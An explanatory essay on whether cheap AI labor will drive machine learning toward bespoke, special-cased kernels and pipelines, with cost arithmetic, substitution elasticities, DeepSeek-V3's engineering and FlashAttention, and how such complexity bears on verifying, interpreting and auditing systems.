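# Cheap AI labor and the drift toward bespoke, heavily special-cased machine learning systems

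## What is the claim, and what has to be true for it to matter?

Machine learning systems run on expensive chips, and skilled engineers can often get more work out of the same chips by rewriting the software for one job. Companies do this selectively because the engineers are expensive too. If AI systems come to do such work cheaply, companies may do far more of it, and machine learning may drift from general software toward bespoke systems, each built for a single workload, model or machine rather than a whole class of them. This would matter for AI safety if people could no longer check the resulting systems, which is a separate question.

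Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the arithmetic in a large language model. A company can keep one general routine that multiplies matrices of any size on any of its chips, or it can add fifty specialized routines, one for each of ten common sizes on each of five kinds of chip. Each specialized routine computes the same thing as the general one but should be faster on its own size and chip. The company then has to maintain all fifty, the code that picks the right routine for each call, and the general routine, which it still needs for other sizes. A sixth kind of chip would require ten more routines. Each of the fifty is a special case, which here means code or training that applies only under a stated condition.

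Anthropic already does something like this for whole families of chips. It runs its Claude models on hardware from Amazon, Google, NVIDIA and AMD. In a video for investors that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) transcribed, co-founder Tom Brown said that each chip "needs its own tailored software stack and inference stack" (inference means running a finished model), and called this expensive. The prediction is that the same tailoring will reach units much smaller than these four chip families.

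### Kernels, compilers and pipelines

Most of these chips are GPUs, graphics processing units, which hold thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU or similar chip. A typical kernel for matrix multiplication cuts the output into square tiles. For each tile, a group of arithmetic units copies the rows and columns it needs from the two input matrices out of the chip's large, slow main memory into a small, fast memory, multiplies and adds them there, and writes the finished tile back. Somebody has to choose the tile size and the copying order, and the best choice depends on the matrices and the chip. With tiles of 128 by 128, an output of 4,096 by 4,096 divides exactly into 32 rows of 32 tiles. An output of 4,100 by 4,100 leaves a strip four numbers wide along two edges, and a general kernel needs extra code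 to handle it. A kernel that only handles outputs of 4,096 by 4,096 can leave that code out.

Moving data can take longer than doing arithmetic on it. Saponati (2026), in *what if we make research compute-bound?*, gives the usual measure, arithmetic intensity, which is the amount of computation divided by the amount of data movement. Multiplying two *n* by *n* matrices takes about 2*n*³ arithmetic operations and moves at least 3*n*² numbers (two matrices in, one out). That makes 2*n*/3 operations per number moved, or roughly 2,700 when *n* is 4,096. Multiplying one of those matrices by a single column of numbers takes only about 2*n*² operations, but the chip still has to load all *n*² numbers in the matrix, so it does only about two operations per number loaded. Arithmetic limits the speed of the large multiplication, while the small one leaves the arithmetic units mostly idle, waiting for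 data, so a kernel that suits one will suit the other badly. A language model does something like the large multiplication when it processes a long prompt, and something like the small one when it produces a reply word by word for a single user.

Engineers can also reduce copying by merging operations. A fused kernel does the work of several kernels without sending the intermediate results to main memory. Suppose a model multiplies two matrices, adds a constant to each column of the result, and then sets every negative number to zero. With three separate kernels, the first writes its result to main memory, and the other two each read it and write it back, for a total of five transfers. A fused kernel writes only the final result, which is one transfer. If the result is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with two bytes per number, each of the four transfers avoided is about 34 megabytes. But the fused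 kernel works only for this sequence of steps. If a model designer swaps the last step for a different function, somebody has to edit the kernel.

A program may do this specialization instead of a person. A compiler translates general code into instructions for a particular chip, and compilers for machine learning already fuse many operations and choose many tile sizes automatically. An engineer with a month to spare can therefore either write a better kernel for one job or improve the compiler for every job that uses it.

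Kernels and compilers affect how fast a chip carries out a given computation. A pipeline is the whole chain of steps, from data collection to serving, that produces and runs a model. Engineers gather text, filter it, train a model to predict it, train the model further on tasks with automatic graders, compress the result and connect it to users. Special cases can enter at any step, such as a filter for the pages of one website or extra training for one type of spreadsheet. Unlike special-cased kernels, which leave the model's outputs unchanged apart from rounding, a filter or a round of extra training changes what the model learns.

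### Where the prediction comes from

In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel raised a version of this idea with Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). Sutton is known for the "bitter lesson", his 2019 thesis that general methods which exploit growing computing power beat built-in human knowledge. Patel read the thesis as a point about growth rates, since fine-tuning by expert researchers works but scales much worse than computing power, which grows exponentially. Sutton agreed. Patel then asked about the period after AGI (artificial general intelligence), when the researchers are themselves programs and their number can grow as fast as the supply of chips. He asked whether it might make sense to set millions of them to work on "good old-fashioned AI", the older tradition of writing knowledge and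 rules into a system by hand.

Sutton did not much like the question and replied that if AGI already exists, "then we're done". Patel pointed out that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was already superhuman when its successor AlphaZero surpassed it, so a superhuman system can still be improved on. Sutton answered that AlphaZero improved on AlphaGo precisely by doing without human knowledge and learning from experience, and Patel agreed that this was true for Go. When Patel asked again whether added complexity would still be a false path with billions or trillions of AI researchers, Sutton conceded that the bitter lesson is an empirical observation about 70 years of history and need not hold for the next 70. Sutton then turned to how copies of an AI might share what they learn, and did not answer Patel's question.

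Patel does not seem to expect hand-built AI to return either. In a follow-up episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast the next month, he predicted that if language models reach AGI first, the successors they build will "almost certainly be based on Richard's vision".

A weaker prediction deserves a longer examination. It was one answer to Patel's question in online discussion of the interview, and it is based on prices rather than hand-written knowledge. A machine learning researcher who costs $1 million a year costs about as much as 30 H100s, which are NVIDIA GPUs common in data centers. Once AGI exists, the equivalent of one researcher will probably need much less hardware than that, partly because one set of chips can serve many requests at once. Some intellectual work that saves on chips, but would lose money at a human researcher's salary, will then become profitable. Machine learning should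 therefore become more labor-intensive and fill up with fiddly exceptions.

Sutton's point about AlphaZero has little force against this version. A faster matrix kernel adds no human knowledge of Go to a Go program; it only gets to the same move sooner. (The point has more force against special-cased training, where engineers do decide what a model should learn about a particular task.)

The price argument also fills a gap in Patel's. If AI researchers and chips multiply at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant, so hand-tuning stops falling behind, but the growth rates alone don't make it gain ground. Under the price argument, it gains ground once labor becomes cheap enough relative to chips, when a researcher's work costs, say, three chips instead of thirty. This doesn't require AGI, because an AI system that was good at writing kernels and mediocre at everything else would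 be enough to start the process for kernels.

We can check the figure of 30 against rental prices. A million dollars divided by 30 is about $33,000 per chip per year, or $3.80 an hour if the chip runs around the clock. In EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), Elias Mercer reported mid-October prices of $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions and $3.53 as the preliminary median of 36 advertised offers. Mercer's *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), also in EconoTimes, gave an implied price of $9.52 an hour at the end of November for the B200, a newer and faster NVIDIA chip.

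| Chip and price | Per hour | Per chip-year | Chips that $1 million rents for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, as the 30-chip estimate implies | $3.80 | $33,300 | 30 |
| H100, advertised median | $3.53 | $30,900 | 32 |
| H100, transactions | $2.74 | $24,000 | 42 |
| B200, implied price | $9.52 | $83,400 | 12 |

So the estimate was about right for the H100, if a little low. The jump from $2.74 to $9.52 for the B200 doesn't mean that arithmetic became three and a half times more expensive, because a B200 does more work in an hour and the two prices come from different measures. Still, an engineer who frees up a tenth of a B200's time saves about $8,300 a year on that chip, against $2,400 on an H100 at the transaction price, while an AI researcher that runs on B200s must use fewer than twelve of them, rather than thirty, to undercut the human. The salary is also a round number, and halving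 it would halve every chip count in the table. These figures don't settle how cheap AI labor will get, but they put the break-even point at a few dozen chips per researcher at most, so AI labor must run on very little hardware to be cheap in the sense the argument needs.

### Three links that can break separately

Getting from cheap labor to a safety problem takes three steps:

1. Cheap skilled labor leads companies to build more special cases.
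2. More special cases make the whole system more complex.
3. The added complexity makes the system harder to verify, to interpret or to audit.

Cheap labor might not produce special cases at all. AI engineers who could write fifty kernels could also improve the compiler until those kernels are unnecessary, or look for a better general method of training. Some of the online replies to Patel's question objected on these grounds, asking why the spare labor wouldn't go back into deep learning. A special case also has to save more than it took to build before the workload changes, which may be soon because the field replaces its models every few months.

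Special cases also don't always add complexity, if complexity means how much a person has to take in before they can predict what the system will do. Fifty specialized kernels are more code than one general kernel, but each may be shorter because it can drop the code for awkward edges. If engineers generate all fifty from one template, a reader needs to study only the template and a table of settings. If fifty AI agents each write a kernel with its own tricks, the reader has to study all fifty. Complexity also depends on whether the special cases interact, and ten that do can easily be worse than fifty that don't. Any one matrix multiplication uses exactly one of the fifty kernels, so there are fifty cases to think about. Ten optional filters in a data pipeline, each of which may be on or off, allow 2¹⁰ or 1,024 combinations, and a change to one filter can alter what the next one receives.

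Even real complexity may not make checking much harder. All fifty kernels have the same exact specification, which is to return the product of the two matrices to within a stated rounding error. A tester can compare each kernel's answers with those of a slow, simple routine without understanding any of the tricks inside, though this covers only the inputs tested. And if AI labor is cheap enough to write the kernels, it may be cheap enough to test them or prove them correct. The prediction therefore matters for safety only if the work of checking grows faster than the labor for checking gets cheaper, which may be true for some kinds of checking and not others.

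### Verifying, interpreting and auditing

Suppose a bank screens loan applications with a trained model that runs on the fifty kernels.

Verifying a program means showing that it meets its specification. The bank's engineers could verify the kernels but not the model's decisions as a whole, because nobody has written an exact specification of a good lending decision.

Interpreting a model means explaining how it computes its outputs from its internal states. For a model that screens applicants, a researcher would want to know which internal numbers track an applicant's income and debts, and how the model combined them when it rejected a particular person.

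Auditing a system means checking how people built it and whether claims about it are true, using records and access to the system. If the bank says it never trained the model on applicants' postcodes, an auditor would ask for the training data, the code that filtered it and the logs of each training run.

The bank could succeed at any one of these and fail at the others. Suppose its engineers prove all fifty kernels correct. If the model discriminates, the kernels will compute its discriminatory decisions without error, and the proof won't help an applicant find out why they were refused. Or suppose the bank has kept perfect records, and the auditor confirms that no postcodes went into training. One kernel may still return wrong numbers at one matrix size, and the records might not show it. Or a researcher might work out exactly how the model weighs income against debt, but nobody can establish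 where the training data came from because the bank deleted the logs.

A special case can likewise make one kind of checking harder without affecting another. If the bank adds a kernel, its engineers have one more program to verify, but the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay the same, so any good explanation of them still holds. If the bank adds a round of training for farm loans, the proofs about the kernels still hold, but the weights change, so the researcher may have to start the explanation over, and the auditor has another step to trace. Fused kernels leave the weights unchanged but make the researcher's work somewhat harder, because some of the internal states the researcher wants to read never reach main memory. The researcher can usually recover those states by running the same weights on slower, unfused code.

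## Why would cheap labor lead to more special-cased systems?

An optimization costs money mostly once, and then saves a little on every hour of computing until somebody replaces it. A company should make it if

*s* × *C* × *T* > *L* + *V* + *M*

where *s* is the share of computing that the optimization saves, *C* is the yearly computing bill for the workload it applies to, and *T* is the number of years it stays in use. *L* is the cost of the labor to write it, *V* the cost of checking that it works, and *M* the cost of keeping it working as the software around it changes.

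Suppose a company spends $5 million a year running a model that it will replace in six months. An engineer finds a way to cut the computing cost by 2%, which would save $50,000 over those six months (0.02 × $5 million × 0.5). If the work takes ten weeks of an engineer who costs $1 million a year, the labor alone costs about $192,000, so the change isn't worth making. If an AI agent can do the work for $5,000, and checking the result costs another $10,000, the company saves $35,000, minus upkeep.

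The engineer also takes ten of the 26 weeks to finish the optimization, which saves nothing until then, so the actual saving is closer to $31,000. An agent that finishes in a week would save $48,000.

The rule also gives the smallest workload worth optimizing. A 2% saving over half a year comes to one cent per dollar of the yearly bill, so the bill must be at least a hundred times the cost of the work. That is about $20 million a year for the engineer, with the same $10,000 of checking, and $1.5 million for the agent. The company can then use agents to optimize smaller parts of a workload. If one matrix size accounts for a tenth of the $5 million bill, and a special kernel would do that part with 10% less computing, the kernel saves $25,000 in six months, which is enough to pay for an agent but not an engineer.

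This is the main reason to expect special cases in particular, and not just more optimization of every kind. An improvement to everything a company runs has a large *C*, so companies could already afford many such improvements at human salaries. When the cost of a job falls from $200,000 to $15,000, the newly worthwhile jobs are the ones that save something between those two amounts. They save so little because the gain is slight or because they apply to very little, and the second kind are special cases. (Some general improvements, such as a new compiler, were also too expensive before, and cheap labor brings those within reach too.)

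### What if checking stays expensive?

The agent's $5,000 cost may keep falling, but the $10,000 cost of checking may not if people still do it. The table gives the smallest yearly bill at which the same 2% saving over six months pays for itself, excluding upkeep.

| Labor | Checking | Smallest yearly bill |
|---|---|---|
| $192,000 | $10,000 | $20.2 million |
| $5,000 | $10,000 | $1.5 million |
| $50 | $10,000 | $1.0 million |
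| $50 | $100 | $15,000 |

The first drop in the cost of labor, about 38-fold, greatly lowers the threshold. A further hundredfold drop lowers it by only a third, because by then checking makes up nearly all the cost.

A company in the third row could write far more optimizations than it can afford to check. It might choose ones that are easy to check, such as kernels with an exact specification, or it might skip checking. Skipping a check makes sense for the company if the check would prevent less than $10,000 of expected losses, such as a 4% chance of an error that costs it $200,000. But the company counts only the losses it bears itself, so it will check too little if errors mostly hurt its customers. Small risks also add up. If each of 100 unchecked changes has an independent 1% chance of containing a serious error, there is a 63% chance that at least one does.

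Checking has become much cheaper too, according to Dan Luu, a programmer who has verified processor designs and worked on the index of Microsoft's Bing search engine. In *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, Luu recalls often seeing an optimization worth perhaps 2%, estimating how many person-days it would take to verify that it worked, and deciding on that basis whether to go ahead. Luu estimates that this work now takes a thousandth of the human time or much less, and that its dollar cost has fallen around a thousandfold, based on metered AI prices and a Bing engineer's pay. By Luu's account, then, *V* fell along with *L*, and the last row of the table is the right comparison.

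One of Luu's examples is a program that plays the board game Azul using many threads, or streams of instructions that run at the same time. Threads can interleave differently on each run, so a bug may appear in one run and not the next. The usual remedy is to log enough detail to replay a run exactly. Luu thought this would have taken days to a week by hand, but an agent can do it in a loop, adding more logging each time a replay differs from the original.

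Checking stayed hard for some changes to the same program. Many of its optimizations change which move the program chooses, and there was no easy way to tell whether a faster program with slightly different moves played better or worse. Current models are poor at designing experiments, so Luu had to set up the comparison before agents could optimize against it. Luu guessed that people who optimize language models face the same problem. In a postscript, Luu added that getting a first experimental result had become much faster, but making a result really rigorous took as long as before, or longer. That remark is about benchmark results, not about proving code correct, and the account is one expert's rough estimate. Still, it suggests that *V* fell a lot where a machine can recognize the right answer, and much less where somebody has to decide what counts as better.

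Failed attempts also cost money. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents failed 75% of complex tasks in writing inference code. At that rate, our company would pay $20,000 for four attempts to get one that works. If a person had to fully check all four, the checking would cost another $40,000 and the job would lose money. If an automatic test rejected the three failures at almost no cost, leaving one for a person to check, the job would cost $30,000 to save $50,000.

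When attempts are cheap, ideas that will probably fail can still be worth trying. Luu used to pass over ideas that might not speed anything up, because building enough of one to measure it took too many hours. An idea with a one-in-five chance of saving the $50,000 is worth $10,000 on average. That doesn't justify two weeks of the engineer's time, which costs $38,000, but it does justify using an agent for $1,000.

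### Software for one workload

In a reply that Luu quoted, Marc Brooker of Amazon predicted custom software "fitted to a particular workload rather than a class of workloads" and called this very likely. Luu thought it "pretty inevitable" and tried it by having an agent tune a text-search program for Luu's own queries. Launching the job took Luu about two minutes, and after one pass the program was 2% faster than the standard one on queries the agent had not seen.

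Brooker was reminded of FFTW, a library for Fourier transforms that times several methods on the user's machine and keeps the fastest for the given transform size. In FFTW, a general program does the specializing by fixed rules. Brooker also recalled the demoscene, in which programmers compete to write tiny, fast graphics programs, often for one particular machine. One demo used its own code as the image it painted onto surfaces, so the processor had less to fetch from memory, but editing the code would also have changed the picture.

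Michael Malis, who works on the database pgrust, told Luu that such optimizations are now easy enough for a team to add as needed after looking at one customer's workload. But Malis also argued that cheap labor makes it much easier to write just-in-time compilers, which translate a program into machine code while it runs. Malis thinks they are rare only because they were so hard to write. Such a compiler also produces code for one job, but people maintain only the compiler.

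Besides adding speed, tailoring can help pieces of software work together. *Bespoke software is the future* (Zakaria, 2026) recalls a joke among Google engineers that their internal software was nothing special, and that its advantage came from pieces that people had built to work with each other. On this view, general tools rarely fit together well. The *s* in the break-even rule can therefore understate the benefit of tailoring, since a company may also spend less on the code that connects one general tool to another.

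### Induced innovation and the elasticity of substitution

Economists call part of this induced innovation. The economist John Hicks argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when the relative prices of inputs change, inventors look for ways to use less of whichever input has become relatively expensive. The usual example is a rise in wages that leads factories to develop labor-saving machines. Cheap AI labor instead makes computing the relatively expensive input, so people should look for inventions that save computing.

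Hicks's theory doesn't predict whether those inventions will be special kernels or better compilers, or how much labor a company will add. That amount depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If labor becomes 1% cheaper relative to compute, a company that minimizes its costs will use about σ% more labor per unit of compute.

Suppose labor becomes 100 times cheaper relative to compute.

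- If σ is 0.7, the company uses 100^0.7, or about 25, times as much labor per chip. Each unit of labor costs a hundredth of what it did, so spending on labor falls to a quarter of its former level relative to spending on chips.
- If σ is 1.5, it uses 1,000 times as much labor per chip, and relative spending on labor rises tenfold.

The prediction of more special cases holds even if labor's share of the budget doesn't grow, because in the first case each chip still gets 25 times as much labor. But σ must be well above zero. At σ = 0, extra labor is useless without more chips, just as a second driver in the same taxi adds nothing, however little the driver charges.

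The standard formula behind these numbers is the CES production function (for constant elasticity of substitution). With equal weights it is

*Y* = (½*W*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here *Y* is output, *W* is labor and *K* is compute, each set to 1 at the start. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so *W*^ρ shrinks toward zero as labor grows. With compute fixed at 1, output therefore cannot exceed (½)^(1/ρ), no matter how much labor the company adds. This ceiling is about 5.7 times the starting output for ρ = −0.4 (σ ≈ 0.7) and 32 times for ρ = −0.2. At ρ = 0 there is no ceiling.

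### AI labor runs on chips too

Most of an agent's cost is the cost of the chips it runs on, so its labor can also be measured in chip-hours. At $2.74 an hour, the October price for an H100, the $5 million workload uses about 1.8 million chip-hours a year, and a 2% saving over six months frees 18,250 of them. The $5,000 spent on the agent would rent about 1,825. The agent therefore saves ten chip-hours for each one it uses, and this ratio holds if rents double, because the agent's cost doubles too.

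When chips get more expensive, human engineers become cheaper relative to compute, but AI engineers don't, because they run on chips too. Their work becomes cheaper relative to compute only when it takes fewer chip-hours. Human checking, like human engineering, is easier to justify when chips are scarce. Human checking that costs $10,000 is equivalent to 3,650 chip-hours at $2.74 an hour, but to only a third as many if chip rents triple.

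*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two effects of better technology. AI can do more research per unit of compute, which lowers the price of work that agents already do. The share of tasks that only humans can do also shrinks, so more work, possibly including checking, is paid for at chip prices instead of human salaries. Because the research tasks in this model are complements, the ones that only people can do increasingly hold back the rest. The third row of the earlier table shows the same effect, with checking as the human task.

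Cheap units of labor can still add up to a large bill. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in November that the median researcher there used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000, or 60% of the yearly cost of the engineer in the example. The same $2,400 a day would rent about 36 H100s around the clock. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower, since list prices include a profit. Udinmwen reported that the heaviest users reach $23,000 a day. Luke Emberson's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, found that usage, measured at list prices, has recently doubled about every month. A year of that growth would multiply the bill about 4,000 times, so it can't go on for long.

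Total spending on agents can rise even as the price of each task falls. If the price falls tenfold and researchers set agents fifty times as many tasks, spending rises fivefold. That would fit a price elasticity of demand above 1. The growth in OpenAI's spending is weak evidence for such an elasticity, though, because agents also became more capable, and people would have used more of them at constant prices. An agent that spends a night looking for a 2% saving also occupies chips that could have served customers or run experiments, so a company with few chips to spare may turn down optimizations that would be profitable at market rents.

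### Experiments need chips as well

Optimizations also have to be tested, and the cost of testing depends heavily on the kind of optimization. Timing a new matrix kernel takes minutes on one chip. Suppose instead that the 2% saving comes from a change to how the company trains a model, that each test run costs $10,000, and that telling a 2% gain from noise takes five runs with the change and five without. The tests cost $100,000, twice what the change would save, even if the agent works for free. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for experiments as a possible bottleneck, separate from labor, the compute that agents run on, and the compute for training.

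In March 2024 the research organization Forethought asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies with the same skills replaced each employee. Each copy would think 30 times as fast, which would make 900 times as much labor, but compute for experiments and training would grow only at its recent rate. The researchers first estimated how much faster a large project of their own would have gone. They then estimated how long several years of ordinary AI progress would take and considered what might get around the bottlenecks. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) gives the individual answers.

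| Researcher | Own project | Progress in the field |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% faster | 3 years' worth in 2 years; 30 years' worth in 10 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times faster | 5 years' worth in 18 months |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times faster, perhaps much more | 60 years' worth in 3 years |
| 4 | 10 times faster | 3 years' worth in 0.3 years; 10 years' worth in 3 or 4 |
| 5 | no estimate | 3 years' worth in 1 year; 10 years' worth in 1 or 2 |

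Forethought summed these up as progress 2 to 20 times faster, far short of 900. Most of the five named the time that experiments take to run as the main limit. They disagreed about how much better AI researchers could use the same chips. One thought that companies already use their GPUs very efficiently, particularly for large experiments, while another expected several changes, such as lower-precision arithmetic and adjustments to a model's architecture, to each double efficiency. One warned that extra researchers may just make work for each other by having to review each other's code, which in the break-even rule would raise *V* as *L* falls. Another thought AI researchers might produce many more specialized models, because fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a narrower task) needs little compute and is short of talent.

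These answers are guesses from only five people, all from the interviewers' own networks. The scenario also assumes extra compute for running the AI copies, whereas a real company would have to divert chips from other uses. We can still compare the answers with the CES formula. With compute at 1 and labor at 900, the formula gives progress about 4.8 times faster for ρ = −0.4, 10 times for ρ = −0.2 and 30 times for ρ = 0. A range of 2 to 20 times corresponds to ρ between about −1 and −0.07, or σ between 0.5 and 0.93.

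The true value of this elasticity matters a great deal in the dispute over whether AI systems could improve AI software faster and faster without more chips, known as a software intelligence explosion. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* sets out both sides. Sceptics say that machine learning researchers have to run experiments to find out what works. They argue that more researchers won't help once the experiments are as well designed as they can be, and that new ideas become harder to find. Epoch AI conceded that nobody had a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, but pointed to an estimate of 0.7 between labor and capital in American manufacturing. Davidson calculates that this value would cap progress at about six times its present speed.

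Davidson found such a cap implausibly low and thought ρ was most likely between −0.2 and 0. Economists estimate these elasticities from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies by about a factor of two, but the scenario applies them across several orders of magnitude. The data also cover increases in the number of workers, but not in their intelligence or speed. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms need time to reorganize around a new mix of inputs. Fast AI workers might reorganize within weeks. Davidson also argued that research needs experiments rather than compute as such, so more efficient algorithms would let a company run more experiments on the same chips.

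Sceptics respond to that last point that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and those grow along with the models. Davidson replied that training runs had grown faster than the world's supply of compute for a decade, so the number of such experiments must have fallen, yet progress had not slowed. A commenter added that compute for experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years and labor by only three or four, so if neither could replace the other, labor should have become a hard limit long ago. Another commenter objected that compute also became far cheaper over those years, so one has to compare the change in the ratio of compute to labor with the change in their prices.

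Whitfill and Wu (2025) attempted that comparison in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, and their two models gave conflicting results. Compute and labor are strong substitutes in the baseline model, but they can barely replace each other (σ is close to zero) in the model that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. The data on wages and research compute were limited, and the estimates don't settle the matter.

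This dispute matters less for special-casing than for an intelligence explosion. Tuning a kernel to save computing replaces chips with labor, and it works even if inventing a better way to train models takes enormous experiments. A shortage of research compute may even strengthen the motive, because a company that frees 2% of its chips can run more of its delayed experiments. The important condition is that an optimization can be tested at little expense, so cheap labor should produce special cases in kernels and serving code first. Changes to how large models are trained should come more slowly, though small fine-tuned models may be an exception.

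## What does labor-intensive optimization by people look like?

Skilled people already tune software by hand for particular chips, usually where the computing bill is large and sometimes for fun. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did this to train a large model on a modest number of chips. A small group of researchers has rewritten one operation, attention, for successive generations of NVIDIA chips. Hobbyists, students and professionals also compete to train a small model as fast as they can.

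### DeepSeek-V3

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a language model with 671 billion weights. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimates that training took 2.788 million chip-hours and cost $5.6 million at $2 an hour, not counting earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China with slower links between chips.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and each token (a word or part of one) goes through only eight of them, plus one that all tokens share. The 256 experts are spread across 64 chips in eight machines, so the chips constantly send tokens to each other. In DeepSeek's setup, this communication took about as long as the computing, so chips that did first one and then the other would have spent about half their time waiting.

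DeepSeek's engineers hid nearly all of this delay by pairing two batches of data, so that a chip computed on one while it sent the other. They reserved 20 of the 132 processor blocks on each H800, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors, for communication. They wrote parts of the communication code in PTX, a low-level instruction language that programmers normally leave to the compiler. They also tuned the size of the data chunks so that the traffic would interfere less with the other 112 blocks.

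DeepSeek also fitted V3 to its network. Chips in the same machine exchange data at 160 gigabytes per second, 3.2 times the 50 gigabytes per second between machines. V3 therefore sends each token to at most four machines. The token crosses the slower network once per machine, and the faster links then carry it to the chips that hold its experts. By DeepSeek's estimate, V3 could have used 13 experts per token (4 × 3.2) with the same communication overhead. The rule limits which experts a token can reach, so unlike an ordinary kernel, it affects the model's outputs.

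Most of V3's matrix multiplications use 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles their speed compared with 16 bits. The format has one bit for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the fraction, so between 1 and 2 it can represent only 1, 1.125, 1.25 and so on up to 1.875. DeepSeek needed two corrections to train with such coarse numbers:

- **Scaling.** Engineers usually scale a whole matrix so that its largest number just fits the format. One unusually large number then pushes the others toward zero, where many of them vanish. DeepSeek gave each group of 128 activations (the numbers that one layer passes to the next) and each 128 by 128 block of weights its own scale, so an outlier affects only its own group.
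- **Adding.** The H800's matrix units keep only about 14 bits while they add up 8-bit products. When DeepSeek tested sums of 4,096 products, the largest relative error was nearly 2%. Its kernel therefore moves the partial sum to the chip's ordinary arithmetic units after every 128 products, and these add it up in 32 bits. The move holds up one group of threads, but on an H800 a second group can keep multiplying in the meantime.

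The engineers kept attention, the output layer and a few other sensitive parts in higher precision. They first tested the method on two smaller models, where the training loss (the error that training tries to reduce) stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version's. DeepSeek called the second correction a compromise forced by a hardware deficiency, and asked chip makers for more precise addition and built-in support for small scaling groups. NVIDIA had already announced similar support for scaling groups in its next generation of chips.

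DeepSeek uses two more setups to serve the finished model. One processes prompts on units of 32 chips and copies the busiest experts onto extra chips as demand shifts, for example every ten minutes. The other generates replies on units of 320 chips, with one expert on each chip.

In 2025 DeepSeek published its communication code as a library, *DeepEP*, and credited nine authors. At most, hiding the communication saved as much time as the whole run took, which would be worth $5.6 million. That would pay nine engineers $1 million a year each for about seven months. The saving is larger if we count later models, since DeepSeek could reuse the code.

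One trick in the library relies on behavior that NVIDIA doesn't guarantee. To read incoming data faster, the kernels use an instruction meant for data that stays constant while a kernel runs, even though other chips are writing this data. A chip may keep a copy of constant data in a nearby cache and return the old copy later, and an early version of the trick did sometimes produce wrong results. The engineers then added a modifier that tells the chip not to keep a copy in that cache. In their tests on Hopper, the chip generation of the H100 and H800, the results were correct and the code ran much faster. They published a guess about why the modifier works, and a switch to turn the trick off where it fails.

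DeepSeek had also chosen *DeepEP*'s default settings for its own cluster, and advised other users to rerun the tuning on theirs. Engineers at Tencent soon made the library up to 30% faster. A version for AMD chips leaves out some of the NVIDIA-only tricks, including special PTX loads.

DeepSeek later dropped or replaced much of this work. It rewrote the library so that training like V3's needs four to six processor blocks for communication instead of 24, at the same speed or better. A formula now sets the number of blocks, which used to require tuning, and the switch for the risky loads applies only to the old functions. V3's schedule for pairing batches fed data in from both ends of the chain of chips, which meant storing two copies of the weights. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), feeding from both ends turned out to be unnecessary.

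*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps V3's training framework and an adjusted version of that schedule. It also fuses sending tokens and computing the experts' outputs into one kernel, which in general use runs 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as good separate kernels. This kernel can hide all the communication only if the chip's peak speed is at most 6,144 operations per byte the network can carry. That limit depends on the model's dimensions, and 6,144 is the figure for the largest V4 model. In a later variant, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), most layers run in 15 kernels when processing a prompt and 11 when generating text.

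### FlashAttention

Attention is the step in which a language model relates each token to the others. The model computes a score for every pair of tokens by multiplying a matrix of "queries" by a matrix of "keys". The softmax function turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1, and the model uses these to average the rows of a third matrix, the "values". A text of 32,768 tokens has a table of about a billion scores, which takes up 2.1 gigabytes at two bytes per score. A layer usually computes many such tables in parallel. A simple program writes each whole table to main memory and reads it back.

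FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, never stores the full table of scores. It computes the scores in tiles that fit into fast on-chip memory and uses each tile immediately. Softmax makes this difficult because each weight is *e*^score divided by the sum of *e*^score over the whole row, and a tile contains only part of each row. Programs also subtract the row's largest score first to avoid huge numbers. The kernel therefore keeps a running maximum, sum and output for each row, and rescales the sum and output when a later tile contains a larger score.

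Suppose the first tile holds one score of 2, with value *v*₁, and the next holds one score of 5, with value *v*₂. After the first tile, the maximum is 2, the sum is *e*⁰ = 1 and the output is *v*₁. The second tile raises the maximum to 5. The kernel multiplies the old sum and output by *e*^(2−5), or about 0.05, and adds the new terms, giving a sum of 1.05 and an output of 0.05*v*₁ + *v*₂. Dividing the output by the sum gives the same answer as softmax over the full row. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, reports that the speedup over PyTorch's standard code is two to three times.

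The mathematics works on any chip, but the kernels have needed rewriting:

| Version | Chip | Top speed, trillion operations per second | Share of the chip's peak | Previous version on the same chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-2 (2023) | A100 | 230 | 73% | about half as fast |
| FlashAttention-3 (2024) | H100 | 740 | 75% | 35% of peak |
| FlashAttention-4 (2026) | B200 | 1,613 | 71% | does not run |

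The figures come from *FlashAttention-2* (2023), from Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues (2024), in *FlashAttention-3*, and from Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention-4*.

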